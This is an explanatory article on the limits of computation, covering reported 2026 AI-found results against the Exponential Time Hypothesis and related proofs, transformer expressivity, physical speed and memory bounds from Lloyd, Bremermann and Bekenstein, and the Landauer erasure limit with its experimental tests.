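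Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, who has long doubted ETH, are organising an independent review. They asked OpenAI for all its raw data, and the company agreed to publish it and to pay for a conference. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026), the University of California San Diego described the review as under way on 19 November. The organisers had not announced a verdict by then, and they say that their participation is not a certification. A preprint by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, dated 25 November, gives another argument against ETH.

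### What the disproof leaves in place

The new algorithms leave P versus NP open, because they are still far slower than polynomial time. They also apply only to problems that translate into 3-SAT without using many more variables, such as map colouring, which needs three variables per country. They do not speed up the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n cities, or subset sum, which asks whether some of n numbers add up to a given total. The best methods for these still take roughly 2^n and 2^(n/2) steps respectively, according to Computational Complexity.

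For the travelling salesman problem, the gain disappears because a natural translation into a formula adds too many variables. It records, for each city, the number of the next city on the trip. With 1,000 cities, each number takes 10 bits, so the formula needs at least 10,000 variables. In general, the translation multiplies the number of variables by log n, but the new algorithm divides the exponent by only about √(log n), so the running time is worse than 2^n. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for many problems whose solution has to be connected. For subset sum, the extra variables come from the addition. The running totals of 100 numbers with 100 bits each need more than 10,000 bits.

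*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows why a *WIRED* headline was wrong to announce that an AI breakthrough had made decades of computer science research "irrelevant". The paper replaces ETH with the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. This hypothesis rules out algorithms for 3-SAT whose exponent is a power of n smaller than n itself, such as n^0.99. The new algorithms don't come close to that. For n = 2^1000, with C set to 1, their exponent is about 0.32n, while n^0.99 is less than 0.001n.

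Brunner and colleagues prove that many limits based on ETH survive in a slightly weaker form under the older Satisfiability Hypothesis. For example, when the problem is to find a round trip through n towns on a map where no roads cross, ETH ruled out any method whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49. Some finer results lose their support because the Satisfiability Hypothesis is too weak to separate an exponent of k from one of k log k, though they may still be true. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is also unproved, and another algorithm could refute it.

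### When the new algorithm becomes faster

A bound that holds for very large n may not help with any formula short enough to write down. To show where the new bound starts to help, the table gives each bound's base-2 exponent divided by n, with C set to 1 and the polynomial factor ignored. For every n, this value is 1 for exhaustive search and 0.386 for the 1.307^n method.

| Number of variables, n | New bound's exponent divided by n |
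|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.05 |
| 65,536 (2^16) | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.97 |
| 2^100 | 0.66 |
| 2^558 | 0.386 |

Apart from trivial formulas with fewer than 16 variables, the new bound beats exhaustive search only when the number of variables, n, is above 65,536, where log log n and √(log n) both equal 4. It beats 1.307^n only above about 2^558 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

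The real constants make the distance far greater. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's algorithm, as published, overtakes the best earlier methods for general 3-SAT only at about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. His improvements reduce this to 2^(8.6 × 10^9). For easier formulas with as many clauses as variables, he lowers the crossover from about 2^33858 clauses to 2^420. Stefan Szeider calculated that OpenAI's main algorithm performs exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^(1.09 × 10^10) variables.

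These figures come from recent preprints and notes, and Majdoddin wrote his paper with Anthropic's Claude models. But V. Tulsyan independently derived the same 2^33858 in a note, and all the analyses put the crossover far beyond the size of any possible formula. Majdoddin also proves that a broad class of similar algorithms can't help with general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, regardless of how their constants are tuned. A self-learning computer would have to find a different kind of algorithm to get a practical gain. Nobody has shown that none exists, and Impagliazzo told AFP that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough.

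### Claims from November 2026

More results followed within weeks. Some would remove a supposed limit and others would establish one.

On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. VP and VNP are the counterparts of P and NP for calculating polynomials by addition and multiplication. The standard example compares the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Both combine every product that takes one number from each row and column, but the permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand multiplications, but no comparable shortcut is known for the permanent. The theorem means that no polynomial-size formula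 or circuit of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent for tables of every size.

This doesn't prove P ≠ NP, because a program can answer a yes-or-no question without calculating such a polynomial. For example, deciding whether a short enough round trip exists doesn't require adding up an expression for every possible trip. Aaronson nevertheless wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away, according to the Czech technology site Root.cz (2026).

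The next day OpenAI published nine more papers. One claims that the exponent for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, is exactly 2.25. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for two n by n matrices, an exponent of 3, and the best exponent published before 2026 was about 2.371. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the schoolbook method takes 10^12 steps, the earlier record gives 3 × 10^9 and the claimed exponent gives 10^9. The paper also claims that no method of this kind can have a lower exponent, though many researchers had hoped for 2.

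Another paper concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about n log n steps for a signal with n points. OpenAI claims to have a method that takes about n√(log n) steps and a proof that this is the best possible in a standard model. If the constant factors were equal, the new method would need about 4.5 times fewer steps for a signal with a million points.

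On 6 November, a company called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed in 2008 that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than classical ones on problems without special structure, if we count only how often they read the input. The company's system used an unreleased Anthropic model and found a complete proof on its third day, according to Root.cz (2026).

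| Claim | Effect on what computers can do | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| VP ≠ VNP | Establishes a limit on arithmetic circuits | Lean proofs from both companies; three separate programs checked Anthropic's; no full human review on record |
| Matrix exponent of 2.25 | Removes a supposed limit above 2.25 and establishes one at 2.25 | Main claims in Lean |
| Fourier transform in n√(log n) | Removes the supposed limit of n log n and establishes a lower one | Main claims in Lean |
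| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Establishes a limit on quantum computers | Lean proof; no peer review yet |

Lean makes a gap in the reasoning very unlikely, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Eurasia Review notes that Anthropic makes this point about its own proof. A Lean proof of a paper's main theorem may also leave out some of the numerical bounds. A limit in a particular model of computing applies only to methods that fit that model.

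### Worst cases and typical cases

The limits on NP-complete problems concern the worst case, and the cases that people need to solve may be much easier. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that measured 855,597 units. The number of possible round trips has almost 99,000 digits, and even a method that took only 2^n steps for n places would need about 10^7519 steps. Yet a team proved in May 2004 that no shorter trip exists. Eurasia Review puts the computing time at about 85 years on a single processor of the time, which is roughly 3 × 10^18 operations at 10^9 a second.

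The team used lower bounds, which rule out vast numbers of trips at once. Every round trip uses two roads at each town, which gives a simple lower bound. Suppose four towns lie at the corners of a square with sides of 3 kilometres. The two shortest roads at each town total 6 kilometres, or 24 for all four towns. This counts every road twice, so no round trip can be shorter than 12 kilometres. The trip around the square is exactly 12 kilometres, so we know it is the shortest without examining the others.

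The Swedish calculation used much stronger bounds of this kind. By June 2003 the team knew that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's trip was at most 69 units, or 0.008 percent, too long. A delivery company could have used it at that point without waiting for the remaining work, which went into settling whether a shorter trip existed.

This one success doesn't show that large travelling salesman problems are always easy. Someone could construct a much smaller map that the same software couldn't solve. Random 3-SAT formulas also become difficult for known methods at around 4.27 clauses per variable. But engineers checking chip designs routinely solve formulas with millions of variables, because those formulas are highly structured.

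Accepting an approximate answer often helps, but it has limits. A clause with three different variables is false for only one of the eight ways to set them, so random guesses satisfy seven-eighths of such clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a higher fraction, even for formulas whose clauses can all be true at once.

Encryption needs problems that are hard in the typical case. A code is useless if only one key in a million is hard to find, so P ≠ NP alone would not make any code safe. Codes rely on further assumptions about particular problems, and new results can cast doubt on them. In December 2026 Anthropic published draft results that included a theoretical quantum algorithm against certain lattice problems. These problems underlie new US encryption standards that were meant to resist quantum computers. Researchers quoted in The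 Block's *‘Big comms failure’* (2026) saw no reason to think that anything was already broken. Impagliazzo says the disproof of ETH isn't a security threat in its current form either, though extensions of it might require stronger encryption.

### What a transformer can compute

Some limits apply only to a particular design, such as the transformer, which nearly all language models use. A transformer processes text in pieces called tokens, and each pass through its fixed number of layers produces one new token. A longer question adds more tokens to process in parallel but no more layers, so a single pass can't carry out an arbitrarily long chain of steps.

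William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise in 2023. If the numbers inside a transformer have limited precision, a circuit with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of simple gates can compute anything the transformer computes in one pass. Theorists believe such circuits can't solve some quite simple problems, such as finding the final order of five cups in a row after a list of n shuffles. A person can work through the list one shuffle at a time. Most theorists think no fixed number of layers is enough for every n, but nobody has proved it, so this is another conditional limit.

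The limit may also be far away. A transformer could combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 20 rounds for a million shuffles. If each round needed four layers, a model with 80 layers could do it in one pass. The theorem doesn't rule out such a model, though training may never produce one.

A model that may write down intermediate steps gets another pass for each new token and can use the text as memory. For the cups, it can write the order after each shuffle, which makes every step easy. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that transformers that can write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P. Outside memory removes the remaining restriction. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that an existing language model, with a simple program to store and fetch text for it, could simulate a universal Turing machine. Anyone claiming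 that transformers can't compute something therefore has to state whether the model may write intermediate steps and use tools.

### The argument of Sikka and Sikka

Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka, in *Hallucination Stations* (2025), argue that language models must fail on tasks above a certain complexity. For a prompt of N tokens, a model's work grows roughly as N², whatever the task. If the task needs more work than that, such as n³ steps, they conclude that the model's answer will be wrong. They add that, for the same reason, a second model can't check the answer, so AI agents are unreliable for complex work.

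This argument is partly right. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems need more steps than a single pass provides, so no model can answer every instance of them in one pass. But the theorem doesn't identify which everyday tasks are among those problems. One of the paper's examples is matrix multiplication, but n³ is the number of steps in the schoolbook method, not the minimum required. Two n by n matrices also fill the prompt with at least 2n² numbers, so the prompt length N is at least 2n², and N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the operations to multiply them, though it may still get the answer wrong because it never learned a suitable method.

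The claim about checking fails for the same example. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product without recalculating it. The checker picks a random list of 0s and 1s, multiplies it by the two original matrices in turn, and compares the result with the list multiplied by the claimed product. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, so it passes 20 tests less than once in a million. For n = 1,000, the 20 tests take about 6 × 10^7 multiplications, against 10^9 for the schoolbook method. Sikka and Sikka also say the answer to the travelling salesman problem is too complex to check. Checking that a trip is the shortest can be very hard in the worst case, but the team that solved the tour of Sweden did it for nearly 25,000 places without listing the alternatives.

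Another reply is that models can write intermediate steps. Sikka and Sikka anticipate this and point out that each step still performs a fixed amount of computation, and that models can't write enough tokens for many tasks. A fixed amount of computation per step doesn't limit the total, since even very long calculations consist of simple steps. The token limit does constrain models, but it comes from engineering and cost, and tools can often get around it. Solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves, which is more than most models could write out, but a model can write a ten-line program that prints them all.

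Sikka and Sikka accept that combining a model with other methods can do better than a model alone. AI agents usually do combine them, so their argument gives little reason to expect agents to fail. Harmonic, for example, has its models write mathematical answers in Lean so that separate software can reject any incorrect step. OpenAI and Anthropic used the same kind of check on the disproofs of ETH. Such checks work only when someone can state exactly what a correct answer is, which is possible for a theorem or a delivery route but much harder for legal advice or a business plan.

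## Calculating the fastest and largest possible computer

When a problem has no shortcut, the only way to finish sooner is to do more operations per second. Physics limits this rate, because a machine's energy determines how quickly its parts can change state. Its energy and size together limit how much information it can store. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd used these limits to calculate that one kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. This figure depends on assumptions that no one knows how to meet, although it is often quoted as a law of nature.

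### How energy limits speed

In quantum mechanics, two states are distinguishable if some measurement can always tell them apart. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 is the simplest change between distinguishable states. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E needs a time of at least

t = h/4E = πħ/2E

to reach a distinguishable state. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, ħ is h/2π, and E counts only the energy above the lowest level the system can have.

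A simple example shows where this time comes from. The amplitude of a state with a definite energy rotates like the hand of a clock, making one turn every h/energy seconds. Suppose a system combines a state of energy 0 and a state of energy 2E equally, so its average energy is E and its amplitudes are (0.707, 0.707). The first amplitude stays fixed while the second makes half a turn in h/(4E) seconds, which changes the amplitudes to (0.707, −0.707). The old and new states are distinguishable because multiplying their amplitudes in pairs and adding the results gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

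The general proof shows that no other combination of energies is faster:

1. After time t, the amplitude for energy level e has turned through an angle θ = 2πet/h.
2. The new state is distinguishable from the old one only if the average of cos θ and the average of sin θ over all the levels, weighted by their probabilities, are both zero.
3. For any θ of at least 0, cos θ ≥ 1 − (2/π)(θ + sin θ).
4. Averaging both sides of this inequality and setting the averages of cos θ and sin θ to zero gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t is at least h/4E.

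By Einstein's formula E = mc², a one-kilogram computer contains 8.99 × 10^16 joules. If all of that energy were available for computing, the machine could do at most 4E/h, or 5.4 × 10^50, operations a second. Dividing it into parts that work in parallel doesn't change the total, because a thousand logic gates that share the energy equally each run at a thousandth of the speed of one gate that uses it all.

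This rate applies to a system that alternates between two states. Margolus and Levitin show that a system passing through a long sequence of different states can run only half as fast, at 2E/h. That is about 3 × 10^33 operations a second for each joule, or 2.7 × 10^50 for a kilogram. Noise slows a machine a little more. According to *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025), a system can never run exactly at the limit if noise gives every possible state some probability.

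### Why Bremermann's figure is four times smaller

The mathematician Hans Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, conjectured that no machine or living thing can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits a second per gram. He counted the bits that flow through all the channels inside the machine. The machine has to measure a bit to act on it, and Bremermann treated every measurement as a measurement of energy. On his reading of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a measurement that lasts t seconds cannot distinguish energies less than h/t apart, where h is Planck's constant. A mass m, with energy mc², can then represent at most mc²t/h bits in that time. For one gram this gives 1.36 × 10^47 bits a second, which he rounded up to 2 × 10^47.

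Bremermann's formula is E/h, and the later one is 4E/h. Bremermann allowed an energy-time product of h for each bit measured, but a change to a distinguishable state needs only h/4. A two-state system can run at 4E/h, so Bremermann's figure isn't an upper bound on bit flips.

Critics also rejected Bremermann's derivation. As Lloyd explains, the uncertainty principle limits how fast a state can change and does not set a minimum time for measuring energy. Bekenstein and Schiffer, in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, consider him partly vindicated, because other arguments also give a limit on communication proportional to energy.

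Under Bremermann's limit, no machine could list all the possible patterns on a grid of 100 by 100 black or white squares, since there are over 10^3000. He thought this showed that faster computers alone would not solve pattern recognition. Computers now recognise images well by learning from examples, which doesn't require such a list.

### Two estimates of memory

A limit on a machine's entropy is also a limit on its memory. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a system with energy E inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

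2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits.

Bekenstein's reasoning used black holes, whose entropy is proportional to their surface area. Suppose someone drops a box into a black hole just large enough to swallow it. The box's entropy disappears with it, while the hole gains mass and therefore area and entropy. The second law of thermodynamics forbids total entropy from falling, so the box can't have held more entropy than the hole gained. That gain is proportional to the size of the box times its energy. This rough argument gives twice Bekenstein's figure, and in 2008 Horacio Casini used quantum field theory to prove a precise version. A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so with one kilogram inside it can hold at most 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

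Lloyd instead estimated how much entropy a kilogram could have in that volume. He assumed all of it was converted to radiation, which would reach a temperature T of 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin. The entropy of radiation with energy E is 4E/3T, which gives 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, or 2.13 × 10^31 bits of memory.

The second figure is nearly 10^11 times smaller because radiation needs far more energy per bit than the minimum set by Bekenstein's bound. Dividing a kilogram's energy among 1.6 × 10^42 bits gives each bit 6 × 10^-26 joules. But even a photon of the longest wave that fits in a litre has about 1.4 × 10^-24 joules, over twenty times as much. Only a few such waves fit, and further bits need shorter waves, whose photons have more energy. In Lloyd's radiation, the average is about 4 × 10^-15 joules per bit.

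Bekenstein's bound holds whatever the sphere contains, so it is the right one to use for an absolute limit. Lloyd's figure is only an estimate, but it is a better guide to what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could store. It depends only weakly on which kinds of particle exist. Ten thousand times as many kinds of light particle would raise it tenfold.

Bekenstein's bound also implies a limit on speed, because information needs time to leave the sphere. Light takes 4.1 × 10^-10 seconds to cross it, so the machine could send out at most about 4 × 10^51 bits a second. The radius cancels in this calculation, so the limit depends only on energy, as Bremermann's did.

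### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" has a mass of one kilogram, a volume of one litre, and the greatest speed and memory that he calculated. Its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion, at a temperature of over half a billion degrees, which he rounds up to a billion. The laptop performs 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second on 2.13 × 10^31 bits, so each bit can flip about 2.5 × 10^19 times a second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the 10-centimetre machine, so a bit can flip between 8 and 9 billion times before a signal reaches it from the far side. Lloyd rounds this to 10^10.

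The laptop is therefore fast only at calculations that split into many nearly independent parts. If each step needed a result from the other side of the machine, the laptop could do only about 3 × 10^9 steps a second, roughly the clock rate of an ordinary processor.

The laptop also has to remove its errors, and wrong bits can leave only through its surface. Lloyd assumes that the laptop radiates them away at its own temperature, which removes about 7 × 10^40 bits a second. It would overheat if it made more than about one error in 7.5 billion operations. At that error rate, the radiation would carry 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun gives out, and the laptop would have to take in the same amount of power.

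Compressing the laptop shortens the distance signals must travel. The extreme case is a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, over 500 billion times smaller than a proton. It has the same energy and so the same maximum speed, but its smaller surface area limits it to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about 5,000 terabytes. A signal can travel around it in less time than a bit takes to flip, so every bit can affect every other at each step.

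Lloyd suggests that someone could program a black-hole computer by choosing how to form the hole, then read the answer from the radiation it gives off. A one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations, and release as much energy as 21 million tonnes of TNT. The idea works only if black holes preserve information about what formed them and someone can decode it. Lloyd says that only a theory of quantum gravity could settle whether this is possible.

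He also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit in each of its roughly 10^25 atomic nuclei. The electrical forces between nuclei and electrons would allow about 10^15 operations per bit each second.

| One-kilogram computer | Bits | Operations a second | Flips per bit while a signal crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one litre | 10^25 | 10^40 | 3 × 10^5 |
| Radiation, one litre | 2 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^50 | 10^10 |
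| Black hole | 4 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^50 | Less than 1 |

Input and output would be slow even for the version made of ordinary matter. Reading 10^23 bits one after another at 10^12 bits a second would take over 3,000 years.

### How much the assumptions contribute

The largest assumption is that all of the machine's mass can be used for logic. In an ordinary computer, nearly all of the energy is locked up in the mass of its particles. A kilogram of lithium-ion battery stores about 9 × 10^5 joules, a hundred-billionth of mc². Putting the battery's energy into 4E/h gives 5.4 × 10^39 operations a second, close to Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter. The assumption about mass therefore accounts for about eleven of the fifty orders of magnitude.

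Lloyd also assumes that the operator of his laptop, which looks like a hot gas from the outside, can know and control the exact state of all 10^31 bits. He says that this is not possible in current practice, and that designers of quantum computers choose low energies and temperatures because high ones are hard to control.

The headline figure also leaves out error correction. If one operation in a thousand failed, the computer's surface could remove errors fast enough for only 7 × 10^43 operations a second. That is over seven million times slower than the headline figure, even before counting the operations needed to find the errors.

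Lloyd points out that small quantum computers already flip bits at the limiting speed, but E in that case is only the energy of the interaction that flips the bit. For a proton in a 10-tesla magnetic field, that energy is 1.4 × 10^-25 joules, which limits the proton to less than a billion flips a second. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) likewise finds that quantum computers reach the limit if E is the energy of the interactions that carry out the logic.

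### Jordan's objection

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how many distinguishable states a machine can pass through in a second. To turn this into a limit on operations, Lloyd assumed that each operation puts the machine into a new distinguishable state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes machines that avoid this. His first design works as follows:

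1. The machine has a set of qubits that does the calculation and a second set that serves as a clock, recording how many steps are complete.
2. If the calculation has G operations, the designer adds at least G idle steps before them and G after them.
3. The machine starts in a combination of many clock readings at once, spread over the first idle steps. No real work has been done at any of these readings.
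4. The forces between the qubits move the whole spread forward along the clock, like a wave.
5. When the spread has reached the final idle steps, the first set of qubits holds the answer, whatever the clock reads.

If the spread covers about G readings, the machine passes through only about three distinguishable states, one before the real steps, one during them and one after, whether G is a thousand or a billion. This is because the spread has to move its whole width before the machine's state is fully distinguishable from the earlier one. The operations still happen in the right order, but nobody could tell exactly when a particular one took place. In a version with 2G idle steps at each end, the final measurement gives a completed calculation at least 88 percent of the time.

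Jordan's design lowers the energy a computation needs without making it faster. As G grows, the clock speed falls in proportion to 1/G, but the energy falls in proportion to 1/G², so operations per second per joule can grow without limit. Making the machine faster would require stronger forces between the qubits as G grows. Jordan leaves open whether any design can run arbitrarily fast with both its energy and its forces limited. It is also unknown whether such low-energy machines could tolerate noise. The simplest clock needs one qubit for every step of the calculation.

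He doubts that physics allows unlimited speed, and suggests that a limit might come from how densely qubits can be packed and how fast signals travel. If neighbouring qubits are 0.2 nanometres apart, about the spacing of atoms, light takes 7 × 10^-19 seconds to pass between them, so an operation on two neighbours can't happen more than about 1.5 × 10^18 times a second, however much energy is available.

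The objection is sound, so Lloyd's figure is a conditional limit, even though the theorem behind it is proved. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, reports Jordan's conclusion that energy alone doesn't determine computing speed. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* nevertheless presents Lloyd's formula as a direct consequence of the theorem. The formula could still hold if an operation were defined as a change to a distinguishable state. *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* suggests something similar, identifying energy with the rate of "raw, low-level" computing. But this definition wouldn't establish how much useful calculation the machine could do.

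### Markov's objection and the speed of light

In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), the computer engineer Igor Markov raises a different objection, that bounds like Lloyd's are too loose to affect practical computers. By his account, chips could keep improving at their historical rate for 150 years before reaching Lloyd's bound and for 600 years before reaching the one calculated by the physicist Lawrence Krauss, while the industry's forecast at the time was 10 to 20 years.

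Engineers sometimes get past an apparent limit by finding a way around one of its assumptions. According to a standard formula for focusing light, lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres could not print features smaller than about 69 nanometres. But chipmakers used them for the 45-nanometre to 22-nanometre generations of chips by distorting the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image came out right. Forecasts can also be too optimistic. The industry expected processors to reach 10 gigahertz at the 45-nanometre generation, but they ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

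Markov finds that the limits on communication are much tighter. At 5 gigahertz, light travels only 6 centimetres in one clock cycle, and signals in a chip's wires are slower, so a signal can't cross the whole chip in that time. In 1960 W. W. Bledsoe had already concluded from Bremermann's conjecture and the speed of light that no computer of ordinary density could fetch data from memory in less than about 10^-20 seconds.

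Markov's best example is David Fisher's 1988 result on how the speed of light limits parallel computing. In t steps, a signal can reach only processors within a distance proportional to t. In three dimensions, their number is proportional to t³, and each can do at most t operations. The total is at most proportional to t⁴, so a calculation that needs T operations takes at least about T^(1/4) steps, however many processors are available. For 10^24 operations, this is about a million steps. On a flat chip, the limit is T^(1/3), or about 100 million steps. These figures leave out constant factors. Many theoretical models of parallel computing ignore distance entirely, so they predict speeds that no physical machine can reach.

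Lloyd's figure is almost useless to a chip designer, as Markov says, but even a loose bound can rule out some brute-force searches. Trying all 2^256 keys of a modern code, at one operation each, would take the ultimate laptop about 7 × 10^18 years. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes a passage that cites Bremermann, Bekenstein and Lloyd as sources of "strict theoretical limits" on self-improving programs. Whether or not these limits are strict, they are far too high to show that improvement would stop soon.

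### Errors to check for

The most common error is to treat a bit flip, the kind of operation that Lloyd counts, as a FLOP. A 64-bit FLOP uses numbers with 53 significant bits, and multiplying two of them by the schoolbook method takes 2,809 one-bit products and about 2,700 one-bit additions. At about five logic gates per addition, the total is around 16,000 gates. If each gate counts as one operation, the ultimate laptop's 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second amount to about 3 × 10^46 FLOP/s. Skipping this conversion overstates the limit by a factor of about 16,000 for 64-bit numbers, and about 600 for the 16-bit numbers common in AI, which have 11 significant bits.

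Differences between versions of the formula matter much less, because they change the answer by at most a factor of four. Published estimates use E/h, 2E/h or 4E/h. Jordan's paper gives the minimum time as h/2E, but Margolus and Levitin proved h/4E.

Confusing energy with power is a more serious mistake. E is the energy a machine contains, in joules, and the bound doesn't require the machine to use it up. A chip's power, in watts, measures how fast it uses energy, so it can't replace E in the formula. The Landauer limit is separate and concerns heat.

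Some estimates also combine the best features of different machines. No single machine has both the black hole's fast communication and the radiation computer's 10^31 bits, and a machine made of ordinary matter has neither.

An upper bound on storage can be mistaken for an achievable capacity. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* applies Bekenstein's formula to a carbon atom's mass and radius and concludes that the atom could, in theory, hold up to about 10^8 bits. Lloyd's method gives about 400,000 bits for the same mass and volume, and reaching even that would require turning the atom into radiation at over 600 million degrees. The quantum computers that Lloyd describes store about one bit per atom.

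## Calculating the energy that computation must use

Energy limits how fast a computer can run, but the heat it must give off depends on how much information it erases. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. Experiments have since come within 1 percent of this minimum. A computer that erased nothing could in principle avoid releasing this heat.

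### Deriving the Landauer limit

The limit follows from counting the states of a memory:

1. Resetting one bit to 0, whatever it held before, halves the number of states the memory can be in.
2. Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, so the memory loses k ln 2 of entropy.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
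4. Surroundings at temperature T gain that much entropy by absorbing kT ln 2 of heat.

Erasing one bit at 300 kelvin releases at least 1.381 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. One joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits, and one watt can erase that many every second. Erasing a terabyte would release at least 2.3 × 10^-8 joules, about the energy needed to lift a one-milligram grain of sand by 2 millimetres.

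A computer must release at least kT ln 2 of energy for each bit of information it loses, though many estimates apply this minimum to every operation. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can be recovered from its output and no information is lost. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Two random inputs hold 2 bits of information and the output holds 0.81, so a computer that keeps only the output loses 1.19 bits and releases at least 3.4 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature.

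Cooling the computer doesn't reduce the total energy needed to erase a bit if the heat ends up in a warm room. The limit is a hundred times lower at 3 kelvin than at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator delivers 100 joules to a room at 300 kelvin for every joule it removes at 3 kelvin, so the minimum total is the same.

### The bead experiment and later tests

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, give a full account of the first experimental test, which they and three colleagues published in 2012. Their memory was a glass bead 2 micrometres wide, suspended in water. A laser switched rapidly between two spots about a micrometre apart, creating two traps with an energy barrier between them. The bead represented 0 in the left trap and 1 in the right. One erasure went as follows:

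1. The barrier started above 8 kT, high enough to keep the bead in its trap for about 3,000 seconds on average.
2. The experimenters dimmed the laser over one second, which lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT.
3. They moved the water past the bead with steadily increasing force, so that it ended up on the left wherever it had started.
4. They stopped the flow and raised the barrier again.

The experimenters used the bead's recorded path and the drag of the water to calculate the heat, which they averaged over hundreds of cycles. The review *Irreversible entropy production, from quantum to classical* (2020) puts the number at 600. When the force acted for τ seconds, the average was about kT (ln 2 + 8.15/τ). This gives 1.5 kT for 10 seconds and just under 1 kT for 30 seconds. A fit that didn't assume Landauer's value put the minimum for very slow erasure at 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.693 kT.

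The result has some weaknesses. Each measurement was uncertain by about 0.15 kT, and the averages left out runs in which the bead ended on the wrong side. The experiment also did not measure the heat from changing the barrier, though simulations suggested it was only about a tenth of the limit.

An erasure process that sometimes fails can release less than kT ln 2 of heat on average without beating the limit. In the slowest runs, which lasted 40 seconds, the average over all cycles was 0.26 kT, but the bead ended on the correct side only about 80 percent of the time, and the minimum for that success rate is 0.19 kT. Single cycles can also release less than kT ln 2, or even absorb heat, because a random push from the water sometimes does the work. Anyone claiming to have beaten the limit therefore has to report the average heat and the success rate.

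*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) describes the bead experiment as a test of partial erasure. Its own apparatus tracked a particle and applied the force that a chosen pair of traps would exert, which avoided having to measure such tiny amounts of heat. In 2016 another group measured 4.2 × 10^-21 joules for erasing a magnetic memory bit at room temperature, 44 percent above Landauer's limit.

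The most recent test uses a tiny vibrating cantilever in air. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) report that slow erasures come within 1 percent of the limit. The work above the limit also falls in proportion to 1/τ, but the cantilever is about 2,000 times faster than the bead for the same extra work. They also trained a neural network in simulation to find better ways of erasing the bit in under a millisecond, and its method needed a quarter of the work of their standard one.

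### Norton's objection and Myrvold's reply

The philosopher of physics John Norton has long disputed the usual derivation. In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (2025), he argues that it confuses missing knowledge with physical entropy. A stored bit stays in one trap, and not knowing which one doesn't give it the entropy of a bead that wanders between both.

Norton nevertheless reaches the same minimum by a different argument. Suppose a single procedure resets the bit from either state and leaves no trace of the old value in the surroundings. The laws of mechanics never merge two different microscopic states into one. The final condition of the bit and its surroundings must therefore include every microscopic state that could have come from 0 and every one that could have come from 1. That is twice as many as before, so entropy rises by at least k ln 2.

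His main objection is that no machine can get near this minimum. At molecular scales, a process can run backwards by chance, and the odds that it has finished depend on how much entropy it has created. Creating k ln 2 of entropy gives odds of only 2 to 1. Odds of 20 to 1 require k ln 20, or about 3k, which is over four times as much.

Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, had already answered an earlier version of this objection with a proof that allows for random fluctuations. If resetting a 0 creates entropy a and resetting a 1 creates entropy b, on average, then

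e^(−a/k) + e^(−b/k) ≤ 1.
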